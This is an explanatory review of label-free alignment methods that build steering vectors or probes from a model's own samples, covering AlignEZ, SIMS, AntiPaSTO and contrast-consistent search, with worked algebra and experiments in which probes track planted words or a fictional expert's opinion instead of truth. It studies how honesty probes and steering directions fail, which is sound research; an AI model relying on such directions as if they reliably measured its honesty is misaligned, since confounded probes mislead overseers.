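# Spurious directions and circular evaluation in label-free alignment from a model's own samples

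## How a direction is built from a model's own samples

Label-free alignment methods aim to make a language model more honest, helpful or accurate without asking people to judge its answers. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) points out that human preference data is expensive and slow to collect, and *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) is motivated by the worry that people may become unable to judge the outputs of more capable models. One family of label-free methods works on the model's internal state. The designer samples text from the model, sorts it into a better and a worse side, looks for a systematic difference in the model's internal numbers between the two, and pushes the model along that difference while it runs. This works as intended only if the difference is the one the designer had in mind.

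### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 28 layers, and each of its activations contains 3,584 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

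An activation is a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in the same space that a researcher takes to represent an intended property, such as truthfulness. Experiments have to test whether the direction does represent that property.

Directions have two uses. To read a property, one projects the activation $h$ on the direction $v$ by taking the inner product $h \cdot v$, and a threshold on that number gives a simple classifier, or probe. To change behaviour, one adds the direction to the activation during generation:

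$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is steering, and *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a steering vector in just these terms. Steering can also remove a direction: for a $v$ of length one, $h - (h \cdot v)v$ has no component left along it.

A good probe may not give a good steering vector. Clark stresses that probe accuracy is a correlation, and that a model may carry information it never uses. If moving an activation reliably changes behaviour, that is causal evidence, but only about the vector's effect. A vector can make answers look more honest by changing something other than honesty.

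### Sorting the samples

The procedure has six steps, in this order: choose prompts, sample responses, sort them into two sides, extract a direction, apply it, and evaluate the result. In supervised steering, people sort the responses, for example by marking one answer as truthful and another as false. The two answers form a contrast pair, meaning two texts that should differ only in the intended property. Any other property that differs systematically between the sides is a confound. Label-free methods have four common ways to sort responses without human labels.

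With opposed persona prompts, the designer asks the model the same question twice, once with an instruction to be helpful or honest and once with the opposite instruction. The prompt determines which side of the contrast each response belongs to, before the model has written anything. Nobody checks whether the response to the "harmful" prompt is in fact harmful.

The designer can also sample several responses to one prompt and ask the same model to rank or score them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a version in which the model grades each of its responses from 0 to 5 against a rubric for the task. That version puts the scores into training data and doesn't extract a direction, but the same scores could also be used to split responses into two sides.

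Majority vote suits problems with a short final answer. The designer samples many solutions from the model and treats the most frequent answer as correct. That answer is called a pseudo-label because it is used as a label but comes from the model itself. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) builds on this signal, which can be wrong when the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

The last choice is the model's confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) ranks trials by the confidence the model states in words and contrasts the top 25 ("Almost certain") with the bottom 25 ("No chance"). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead sorts by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The stated aim of both papers is to find a confidence direction. *Model Whisper* (2025) uses confidence as a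 stand-in for competence, on the premise that a model proficient at a task is also certain about it. It places learned vectors in front of the input and trains them to make the model more certain by lowering the entropy of its next-token predictions.

### Extracting and applying a direction

The simplest extraction is a difference of means. One averages the activations on each side and subtracts:

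$$v = \mu(\mathcal{H}^+) - \mu(\mathcal{H}^-).$$

*Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the origins of this approach. Activation addition, introduced in 2023, takes the difference between the activations that two opposing prompts produce. Contrastive activation addition averages such differences over many pairs of prompts. The confidence papers use the same formula.

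Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps more of the structure. Subtracting within each pair gives $K$ difference vectors, which form the rows of a matrix. SVD decomposes this matrix into perpendicular directions. The first direction maximizes the sum of the squared projections of the differences onto it. The second maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

The difference of means and SVD can give different directions. Suppose activations have two coordinates and four pairs give the differences $(1, 3)$, $(1, -3)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Their mean is $(1, 0)$ because the second coordinate cancels. The sums of squares are 4 for the first coordinate and 36 for the second, so the top SVD direction is $(0, 1)$. Averaging preserves differences that are consistent across pairs, but SVD can select a large difference even if its sign flips in half of the pairs.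 SVD also does not determine the sign of the direction, because $v$ and $-v$ fit the differences equally well.

A third route skips the subtraction and trains a small vector by reinforcement learning. Vakada and colleagues freeze the whole model and add one trainable vector $b_l$ to the output of the feed-forward network in each layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_l(h_l) = W_{\mathrm{down},l}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{up},l}h_l) + b_l.$$

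For Qwen2.5-7B, that makes $28 \times 3{,}584 = 100{,}352$ trainable numbers, compared with roughly 7.6 billion parameters in the model. The model generates a group of responses to each problem, and each response gets a reward of $+1$ if it matches the majority answer and $-1$ otherwise. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives each response's advantage. If five of eight responses end in 42 and three end in something else, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97, so each majority response gets an advantage of about $+0.77$ and each of the others about $-1.29$. Training adjusts the vectors to make responses with positive advantage more probable. If all eight responses agree, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the vectors. Training produces whatever constant shift earns more reward, and no step requires that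 shift to correspond to a concept.

Applying a direction means choosing layers, token positions and a strength. The strength must be high enough to have an effect but not so high that it damages the text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* scales the vector to 3% of the typical length of an activation at its layer, then multiplies it by 2 or 5.

Evaluation reintroduces outside judgements. Adila and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o, and both report gains over the unsteered model. Vakada and colleagues trained on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 without the answers, then scored against the known answers. Clark used the value annotations in DailyDilemmas, a benchmark of 1,360 moral dilemmas.

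### AlignEZ step by step

AlignEZ, a method from Adila and colleagues, carries out the whole procedure with almost no outside data. It targets base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

For each query, the model first describes what a good and a bad answer would look like. The prompt gives the query, states what kind of assistant the model is, and ends with "Your answer to this query should:", which the model completes. A second prompt tells it to pretend to be the opposite kind of assistant. People choose the words that describe the two assistants for each task. For writing, they are "creative" and "dull and boring", and for red-teaming (requests designed to draw out harmful content), "responsible and safety-first" and "malicious". For mathematics, the bad assistant is "useless and misleading". The model's descriptions can stray from the task.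 When Adila and colleagues clustered those from Llama 3.1 8B, one typical trait of the helpful assistant for mathematics and coding was to convince the user of its ethics and its care for their safety.

The model then answers the query twice, once with each description in the prompt, giving $K$ pairs of responses. The description may have little effect on a base model's response, so the method discards pairs whose two responses are too close together in the model's own embedding space. This filter cannot detect pairs that differ in the wrong respect. Adila and colleagues therefore scored the pairs with a separate reward model, which is trained on preference data to rate responses. Across four models and four tasks, the "helpful" response scored higher in between 46.4% and 73.6% of pairs. Chance would be 50%, so the persona prompts sort the samples as intended more often than not, but with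 many errors.

Next comes the decomposition. For each response and each layer $l$, the method records the feed-forward output at the final token, which it takes as a summary of the response. It stacks these vectors into $\mathbf{H}_l^{help}$ and $\mathbf{H}_l^{harm}$, subtracts, and decomposes:

$$\mathbf{H}_l^{align} = \mathbf{H}_l^{help} - \mathbf{H}_l^{harm} = \mathbf{U}\Sigma\mathbf{V}.$$

The directions in $\mathbf{V}$, written $\theta$, span what the paper calls the alignment subspace. The accompanying theory assumes that everything unrelated to the intended property adds only random noise to these directions.

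For each query $q$, AlignEZ chooses which directions to apply by comparing each $\theta$ with the query's activation $\Phi_l(q)$. The designer first decides whether the task is to add helpful content or to remove harmful content, as in resisting jailbreaks. To add content, AlignEZ keeps the directions with $\cos(\Phi_l(q), \theta) \le 0$, on the reasoning that the query does not contain them yet. To remove content, it keeps those with a positive cosine.

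The edit then runs through the selected directions one at a time and changes the feed-forward output $x$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)\,\theta.$$

To remove harmful content, $\alpha = -1$ and $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A component of 0.5 along $\theta$ becomes 0, and a component of $-0.5$ doesn't change. To add helpful content, $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma$ is tanh, which maps any number to between $-1$ and 1. Since $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$, a component of 0.5 becomes about 0.96, and a component of $-0.5$ becomes about $-0.96$.

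So the helpful edit enlarges whatever component is already there, whether positive or negative, and replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$ leaves the edit unchanged. The decomposition does not fix the sign either, because swapping the helpful and harmful responses in every pair would flip the sign of the matrix but leave its directions along the same lines. Only the selection by cosine depends on which way $\theta$ points, and the formulas include no step that orients it. Taken literally, they even select directions on which the query's component is zero or negative and then push that component further down. An implementation might orient the directions in a way the formulas omit, but in the method as published, knowing which response was helpful has surprisingly little influence on the edit.

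Last, the method picks layers. For each layer it computes the length of the query's projection on the selected directions,

$$s_l = \Big\| \sum_{\theta} \langle \Phi_l(q), \theta \rangle\, \theta \Big\|,$$

and edits the layers with the highest scores. Adila and colleagues set the number of layers to five throughout and call the choice arbitrary.

The same method can also be used for contrasts that have little to do with harm. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, the model was prompted for step-by-step reasoning on one side and direct answers on the other. The resulting direction encodes a style of working that the designers expect to help.

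### Repeating the cycle, or leaving the responses out

AlignEZ builds its directions once, while Self-Improving Model Steering (SIMS), by Zhu and colleagues, rebuilds them over several rounds. Each round samples from the model as steered by the previous round. The model generates $K$ responses to each of $N$ prompts, and a preference oracle, which is anything that can pick the better of two responses, compares them. The better responses form the positive set and the worse ones the negative set. SIMS runs both sets through the model, collects activations at every layer, and uses an existing algorithm to learn how to move activations from the negative side towards the positive. The experiments use HPR, which learns a surface separating the two sets, then reflects and rotates activations across it. This edit is more flexible than adding one fixed vector. Zhu and colleagues recommend three rounds.

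The argument that each round improves on the last assumes that the oracle is reasonably accurate, and any error it makes consistently will recur in every round. Zhu and colleagues describe SIMS as free of external supervision, yet in their main experiments the oracle is PairRM, a separate model that compares pairs of responses. A variant, SIMS-PR, drops PairRM and instead asks the model to rank its own $K$ responses in the order that humans would prefer, then keeps the top and bottom responses. Another variant stores responses from earlier rounds and reuses the prompts with the largest margin between the best and worst candidates.

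AntiPaSTO, Clark's method, uses no responses. Its contrast pairs are prompts that differ in one word, "You are honest" or "You are dishonest", followed by the same question. The method runs the model on each prompt, stops at the last token, and takes the difference between the two activations there. Stopping before the model responds keeps accidental features of particular responses out of the signal. Clark estimates that the two activations are about 95% identical, but he argues that something in the model's state must already select between continuations, since the model might answer "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other. As Clark acknowledges, this argument has a gap, because some of the selecting information may sit at earlier tokens, which the model can still access through attention.

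Clark does not steer with this difference directly. In his view subtraction finds directions that separate the prompts, which need not be directions that control behaviour. He uses the difference as a reference axis $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on 800 pairs. The adapter rotates and rescales the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, by an amount that depends on a coefficient $\alpha$. Let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the changes in the honest–dishonest difference when $\alpha$ is $+1$ and $-1$. The main term of the loss is

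$$a = \cos(\delta_+, d_{\mathrm{ref}}) \times \cos(\delta_-, d_{\mathrm{ref}}) \times c,$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the change stays within a small relevant subspace. With cosines of 0.8 and $-0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, $a$ is $-0.24$. Training drives $a$ down, so it rewards an adapter whose two settings move activations in opposite ways along the axis. Two further constraints keep the text fluent and make the model's preferences shift in order as $\alpha$ goes from $-1$ to $+1$.

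Swapping $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ leaves the product $a$ unchanged. The loss is therefore the same whichever setting means "honest", and which one does depends on the random seed. After training, Clark uses a small validation set to identify the honest setting.

### What people still supply

A method is label-free if no human judgement of a sample and no verified answer enters the signal from which it builds its direction. The definition covers the construction only. People may still use labels to tune the method or to test it. By this standard SIMS-PR qualifies. SIMS with PairRM qualifies only if one ignores any preference labels behind the oracle, and Zhu and colleagues themselves present SIMS-PR as the version that ends the dependence on external reward models. None of the methods runs without human input:

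- AlignEZ: the queries, the prompt templates, the pair of keywords for each task, the decision whether to add helpful content or remove harmful content, and the number of layers.
- SIMS: a collection of prompts, the oracle, the algorithm that learns the steering, and the number of rounds.
- SIMS-PR: the same without the oracle, plus the wording of the ranking prompt, which names human preference as the criterion.
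- AntiPaSTO: two opposed words, the template around them, and a validation set that fixes the sign.
- Majority-vote training as in *Label-Free Steering*: problems whose final answers a program can extract and compare, the prompt, and training settings chosen for each task.
- Confidence contrasts: the questions, the scale on which the model states its confidence or the option to abstain, and the number of trials on each side.

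## Why contrasting samples do not single out the intended property

When the two sides of a contrast differ in a confound as well as in the intended property, the extracted direction includes both. The confound's contribution can be calculated with simple algebra.

### What the difference of means contains

Suppose that an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction, plus noise:

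$$h(x) = c + \sum_j a_j(x)\, f_j + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $f_j$ is a direction of length one for feature $j$ (honesty, say, or formality, or length), $a_j(x)$ is the strength of that feature in text $x$, and $c$ is a constant common to all texts. This linear picture is an assumption, though a common one in research on steering. The difference of means cancels $c$, and with enough samples the noise averages out:

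$$v = \mu(\mathcal{H}^+) - \mu(\mathcal{H}^-) = \sum_j g_j f_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the average of $a_j$ on the positive side minus its average on the negative side. Features with equal averages on both sides drop out, which is the purpose of a contrast. Every other feature stays in, in proportion to its gap, and nothing in the sum marks one gap as the intended one.

Suppose the positive responses are on average 1.0 unit more honest, 1.5 units more polished in style and 2.0 units longer, and that the three directions are perpendicular. Then $v = (1.0, 1.5, 2.0)$, its norm is $\sqrt{1 + 2.25 + 4} \approx 2.69$, and its cosine with honesty is $1.0/2.69 \approx 0.37$. Its cosine with style is 0.56 and with length 0.74, so the supposed honesty direction is mostly a length direction. Steering with it adds two units of length for every unit of honesty. It is no better as a probe, because a response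 that is one unit more honest than another but one unit shorter scores a full point lower.

Real features need not be perpendicular, and their overlap can increase or decrease the component of $v$ along honesty. If the length direction had a cosine of $-0.5$ with honesty, that component would be $1.0 - 2.0 \times 0.5 = 0$, even though the responses differ in honesty.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a contaminated direction. They built steering vectors for ten concepts by taking the average activation for each concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. One dataset had a natural mix of topics, and another of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score on a steering benchmark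 fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Both datasets had concept labels, but these only record which concept a text belongs to, not what else the texts have in common.

A confound can also come from the pattern of a model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures on a task with two classes, entailment and contradiction. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 entailments right but only 40 of 100 contradictions. Entailments then make up 70% of its successes and 8% of its failures, so the vector contains about 63% of the difference between the two classes, regardless of what else it captures about good reasoning. The paper calls this outcome inevitable when failures concentrate in one class, and reports the same result for a vector extracted by principal component analysis (PCA),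 which finds the directions of greatest variance.

### Why more samples do not help

Sampling more pairs does reduce the noise. Suppose activations have 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen2.5-7B, and each pair's difference carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate. Averaging over $n$ pairs leaves noise with an expected squared length of $3{,}584 \times 0.25 / n = 896/n$, which adds to the 7.25 from the three gaps. With 100 pairs, the cosine between $v$ and honesty is about $1/\sqrt{7.25 + 8.96} \approx 0.25$. With 1,000 pairs it is 0.35, and with 10,000 it is 0.37. More pairs cannot raise it above about 0.37, because the gaps in style and length are real differences, like the gap in honesty, and averaging does not remove them.

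A large sample also makes the wrong answer reproducible. If two designers each drew 10,000 pairs, they would get nearly the same vector, both about 68 degrees from the honesty direction.

For the same reason, agreement among the pairs is weak evidence that a direction is the right one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering succeeds more often when the individual activation differences point roughly the same way as their mean, and takes high agreement to suggest that the differences approximate the target behaviour well. This correlation helps predict whether a vector will have any effect. But agreement measures how much the differences vary between pairs, so a confound that all the pairs share does not lower it. If every pair had exactly the difference $(1.0, 1.5, 2.0)$, agreement would be perfect and the cosine with honesty would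 still be 0.37.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) does not single out the intended property either. If honesty, style and length differ by the same amounts in every pair, they form a single direction in the matrix of differences, and no decomposition of that matrix can separate them. If the differences vary separately from pair to pair, SVD may return a direction for each feature, but it ranks the directions by size, and the designer still has to work out which feature each one represents.

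### What AlignEZ's theorems assume

Adila and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that AlignEZ works in spite of noisy samples. They simplify the method by editing only the last layer and dropping the nonlinear function, so that the edit becomes

$$h \leftarrow h \pm \frac{h \cdot \theta}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta,$$

with a plus sign to boost a helpful concept and a minus sign to remove a harmful one. The model in their analysis has $S$ harmful, $R$ helpful and $B$ benign concepts, all perpendicular to one another. Each direction $\theta$ has a fixed coefficient $\gamma$ on the one concept it targets. Its coefficients on all other concepts are Gaussian noise with mean zero, with variance $\sigma_{align}^2$ for the other helpful and harmful concepts and $\sigma_{benign}^2$ for the benign ones.

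Let $N = (S+R-1)\sigma_{align}^2 + B\sigma_{benign}^2$ be the total noise one expects in a direction. If the query has a coefficient $\alpha$ on the targeted helpful concept, then the coefficient $\alpha_+$ after boosting satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_+] \ge \left(1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + N}\right)\alpha.$$

(The main text's $S+B-1$ is apparently a slip for the $S+R-1$ in the appendix proof.) For a positive $\alpha$ and no noise, boosting doubles the coefficient. With $\gamma^2 = N = 1$, it multiplies the coefficient by at least 1.5 on average. The companion theorem on removal shows that what remains of a harmful concept is at most a fraction $N/(\gamma^2 + N)$ of the original, plus a small term from the other directions. Under these assumptions, noise weakens the edit but on average does not reverse it.

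One step of the proof requires the mean to be zero. When the edit boosts honesty, every other concept $i$ present in the query adds a cross term $\alpha_i \gamma_i \gamma / \|\theta\|^2$ to the honesty coefficient. If $\gamma_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive, these terms average to zero, and the proof drops them. But if concept $i$ is length and the helpful responses are usually longer, $\gamma_i$ usually has the same sign, and the cross terms do not average to zero.

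In the earlier example, $\theta = (1.0, 1.5, 2.0)$. Suppose a query has coefficients of 1 on honesty, 0 on style and $-1$ on length. Its inner product with $\theta$ is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the "boost" subtracts $\theta/7.25$. Length falls from $-1$ to $-1.28$, and honesty, which the edit was meant to increase, falls by 14%, from 1 to 0.86. Under the theorem, the expected value would be above 1.

The theorems also describe an average over many hypothetical draws of a direction, whereas AlignEZ applies the particular directions it drew. Whether the theorems' noise model holds is an empirical question, and the persona prompts give some reason to doubt it. In the method's own samples, the helpful persona for mathematics and coding tended to declare its ethics, and that habit would recur across pairs instead of averaging out. Adila and colleagues report positive net win rates over the unsteered model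 in 87.5% of their combinations of model and task. Those gains are evidence that the edits often help, but they don't test the noise model, because a direction full of confounds can also improve answers.

### Adding a logical constraint

A designer could require a direction to do more than separate two sides of a contrast. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction that satisfies the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes yes–no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and completes each with "Yes" to give a text $x^+$ and with "No" to give $x^-$. It records the model's activations for each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

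That subtraction sets the difference of means to zero, and with it every average gap $g_j$, including the gap between the words "Yes" and "No". Information about truth remains because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The method doesn't work for persona contrasts, where the intended property is supposed to be on the same side in every pair, so subtracting the averages would remove it along with the confounds.

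CCS then trains a probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the centred activation and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One reads $p(x)$ as the probability that the text is true. The loss for each question has a consistency term and a confidence term:

$$L_{cons} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{conf} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

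The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by returning 0.5 for everything, but the confidence term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$. The probe answers a question by thresholding the average $\tilde p = \tfrac12[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)]$ at 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions into the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall. They argued that the method worked because few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions.

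### An arbitrary feature reaches zero loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that this explanation cannot be based on the loss.

1. Choose any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. For instance, let $h(q) = 1$ if the question has an odd number of words.
2. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$.
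3. The consistency term is $\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$.
4. The confidence term is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$. Since $h$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two numbers is 0, and so is the term.
5. Neither term can be negative, so no probe has a lower loss. The probe's answer is $\tfrac12[h + 1 - (1 - h)] = h(q)$, which is the arbitrary rule.

"Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" both have three words, so the probe outputs "Yes" for both with complete confidence, and its loss is zero. One could equally choose $h$ to be the opposite of the truth.

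A companion theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Given any trained probe and any rule $g$, we can replace both of the probe's probabilities by one minus their value wherever its answer disagrees with $g$. The new probe answers according to $g$. Its consistency term is unchanged, because $(1-p^+) + (1-p^-) - 1$ is $p^+ + p^- - 1$ with the sign reversed, and squaring removes the sign.

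The original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so it equals 0.04 for the pair 0.9 and 0.2 but 0.01 for the flipped pair, 0.1 and 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry and took the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ instead. With this change, the term is 0.01 for both pairs, and the old and new probes have exactly the same loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that the arbitrary probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A linear probe can follow the odd-words rule only if the model's activations contain a suitable feature, and they may not. The theorems therefore remove the reason for thinking that CCS must succeed, but they do not prove that it fails. Whether it succeeds depends on which of the available features training selects.

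### Why the most salient feature tends to win

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tie the selection to variance. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of the two centred activations in a pair on some feature's direction. Both have mean zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

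Large projections make a probe confident, and projections of opposite sign make it consistent, so a direction along which the pairs differ strongly does well on both terms of the CCS loss. Suppose one feature gives the two samples in each pair projections of 2 and $-2$, in either order, and another gives 1 and $-1$. The differences within pairs have variances of 16 and 4. A probe of length one (with $b = 0$) along the stronger feature gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with a loss of 0.014. Along the weaker feature, it gives 0.73 and 0.27, with a loss of 0.072. If truth is the weaker feature, the probe therefore has a lower loss along the other feature than along truth.

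CCS only tends to behave this way, because its loss doesn't fix the length of $\theta$, and a probe twice as long would bring the weaker feature to the same 0.014. The result therefore also depends on the starting point and the course of training. In experiments with planted features, CCS probes that differ only in their random start can settle on different features. Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method that classifies by the top principal component of the differences, which by definition always uses the direction of greatest variance.

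Laurito and colleagues explain how a feature common to both texts in a pair, such as a word in the question, can still affect the difference between their representations. Suppose half of the questions contain word A and half contain word B, and the model has a direction for some combination of the word with the answer. Along this direction, the "Yes" text might exceed the "No" text by 3 when the word is A and fall short by 3 when it is B. The average difference is zero, so centring removes nothing, and the difference still separates A from B. If truth contributes differences of 1 and $-1$, the differences due to the word have nine times the variance of those due to truth. The argument requires that models represent such combinations along separate directions, and Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this.

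Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, measured how much each term of the CCS loss contributes to probe accuracy. They trained probes on one term at a time, using five datasets on which CCS performs well with Llama-2-7B. The confidence term alone gave average accuracies between 81% and 100%. The consistency term alone, which encodes the logic of negation, gave 60% to 70%, and blocking the trivial 0.5 solution by other means did not fix this. On their account, the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, which usually helps because a well-made set of pairs puts the contrasting feature among them. The term still pulls the probe towards high-variance directions when the contrasting feature is weak.

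Schouten and Bloem therefore propose measuring consistency relative to the variance along a direction, so that a low-variance feature can be selected if it reverses consistently within pairs. This would correct the bias towards high-variance features, but the method could still select any other feature that reverses consistently. In their experiments, CCS reached at least 99% accuracy on simple statements about cities and on Spanish–English translations, but about 54% on RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another. They attribute its unreliable results to datasets that fail to isolate a single contrasting feature.

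### Steering well does not identify a direction

A designer may reply that the origin of a direction is beside the point if it steers the model as intended. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, accept that steering works but deny that it shows what a vector represents. Their argument starts from the logits, the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. For small changes to an activation, the logits are approximately

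$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the response of each logit to each coordinate of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. For a model with two coordinates and one output that responds as $J = (2, 1)$, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both raise the output by 2, although they are perpendicular.

This algebra is less secure when applied to real models. A model's vocabulary has far more entries than its activations have dimensions, so $J$ may not send any nonzero vector exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on evidence that $J$ has low effective rank. They estimate that rank from the variance of the activations (about 60 dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) and acknowledge that they have not shown that the low-variance directions are the ones that do not affect the output. $J$ also changes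 from prompt to prompt, while the proof needs a single $v_0$ that works for all prompts.

Their experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs, added a random perpendicular vector of length one, and compared the outputs with those from the original vector. With ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size (the difference in trait scores divided by their standard deviation) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. But a vector of length one may be tiny compared with a steering vector taken from raw activations, in which case the result would be weak evidence that different vectors steer the model equally well.

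An appendix reports a stricter test, in which the added vector is as long as the steering vector. In Qwen, adding it shifted the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this is only 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing the steering vector with a random one, but one would expect about that ratio even if the model ignored no directions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the replacement moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as the addition, which gives an expected ratio of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The ratios for Llama are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so a real effect is more plausible there.

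Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparison of extraction methods bears more directly on label-free steering. For each trait, they compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same data. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from $-0.54$ to 0.32, yet the effect sizes between their outputs were all below 0.27. This is consistent with quite different vectors steering equally well, although two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar outputs. In a further test with a perpendicular vector added, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but it weakens the case for equivalence on truthfulness, the trait that matters most to honesty research.

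They state that steering vectors still shift behaviour in the intended direction, and that the limitation concerns what the vectors represent. Someone who only wants better answers might accept this limitation, but it becomes a problem when the designer also uses the vector as a probe. In the two-coordinate example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ steer identically, but as probes they give 0 and 2 respectively for an activation of $(0, 1)$.

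## Experiments in which a more prominent feature is found instead of truth

An arbitrary feature can reach the lowest possible loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS), but that does not show that training ever finds one. Experimenters can test this by adding a second feature to the data at random, independently of the truth, and comparing the probe's answers with the labels for both features. If the probe fails to find the truth, the comparison shows whether it found the added feature instead.

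### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran several such tests in 2023 on T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla-70B. They took questions from existing datasets, completed each with both possible answers, and trained CCS probes from 50 random starts. They also tried the principal-component method (PCA) that Burns and colleagues had tested, and k-means, which sorts the differences between the paired activations into two clusters. For an upper bound, they also trained a probe on the correct labels.

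The first test used film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues appended the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well without the extra words but only at chance (50%) with them. PCA and k-means instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts with high accuracy, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so perfectly. On DBpedia, a dataset of short texts sorted by topic, PCA and k-means still found Chinchilla's correct answers despite the added words, because the correct choice was the more prominent feature there.

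Because real data rarely contains random words like "Banana", the second test added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, and became clear only when the prompt repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent anyone's opinion, because a feature for whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word in the answer would produce the same results.

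In the third test, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Half of the DBpedia texts were about companies. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she gave a wrong topic because she dislikes capitalism. The final question did not include her opinion. On Chinchilla, the CCS probes differed only in their random initialization, yet almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on all topics.

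The fourth test, which had no planted feature, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It compared three prompts: a plain one, one with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and one that attributed this instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was worst with the plain prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects the model's knowledge should not depend on such wording.

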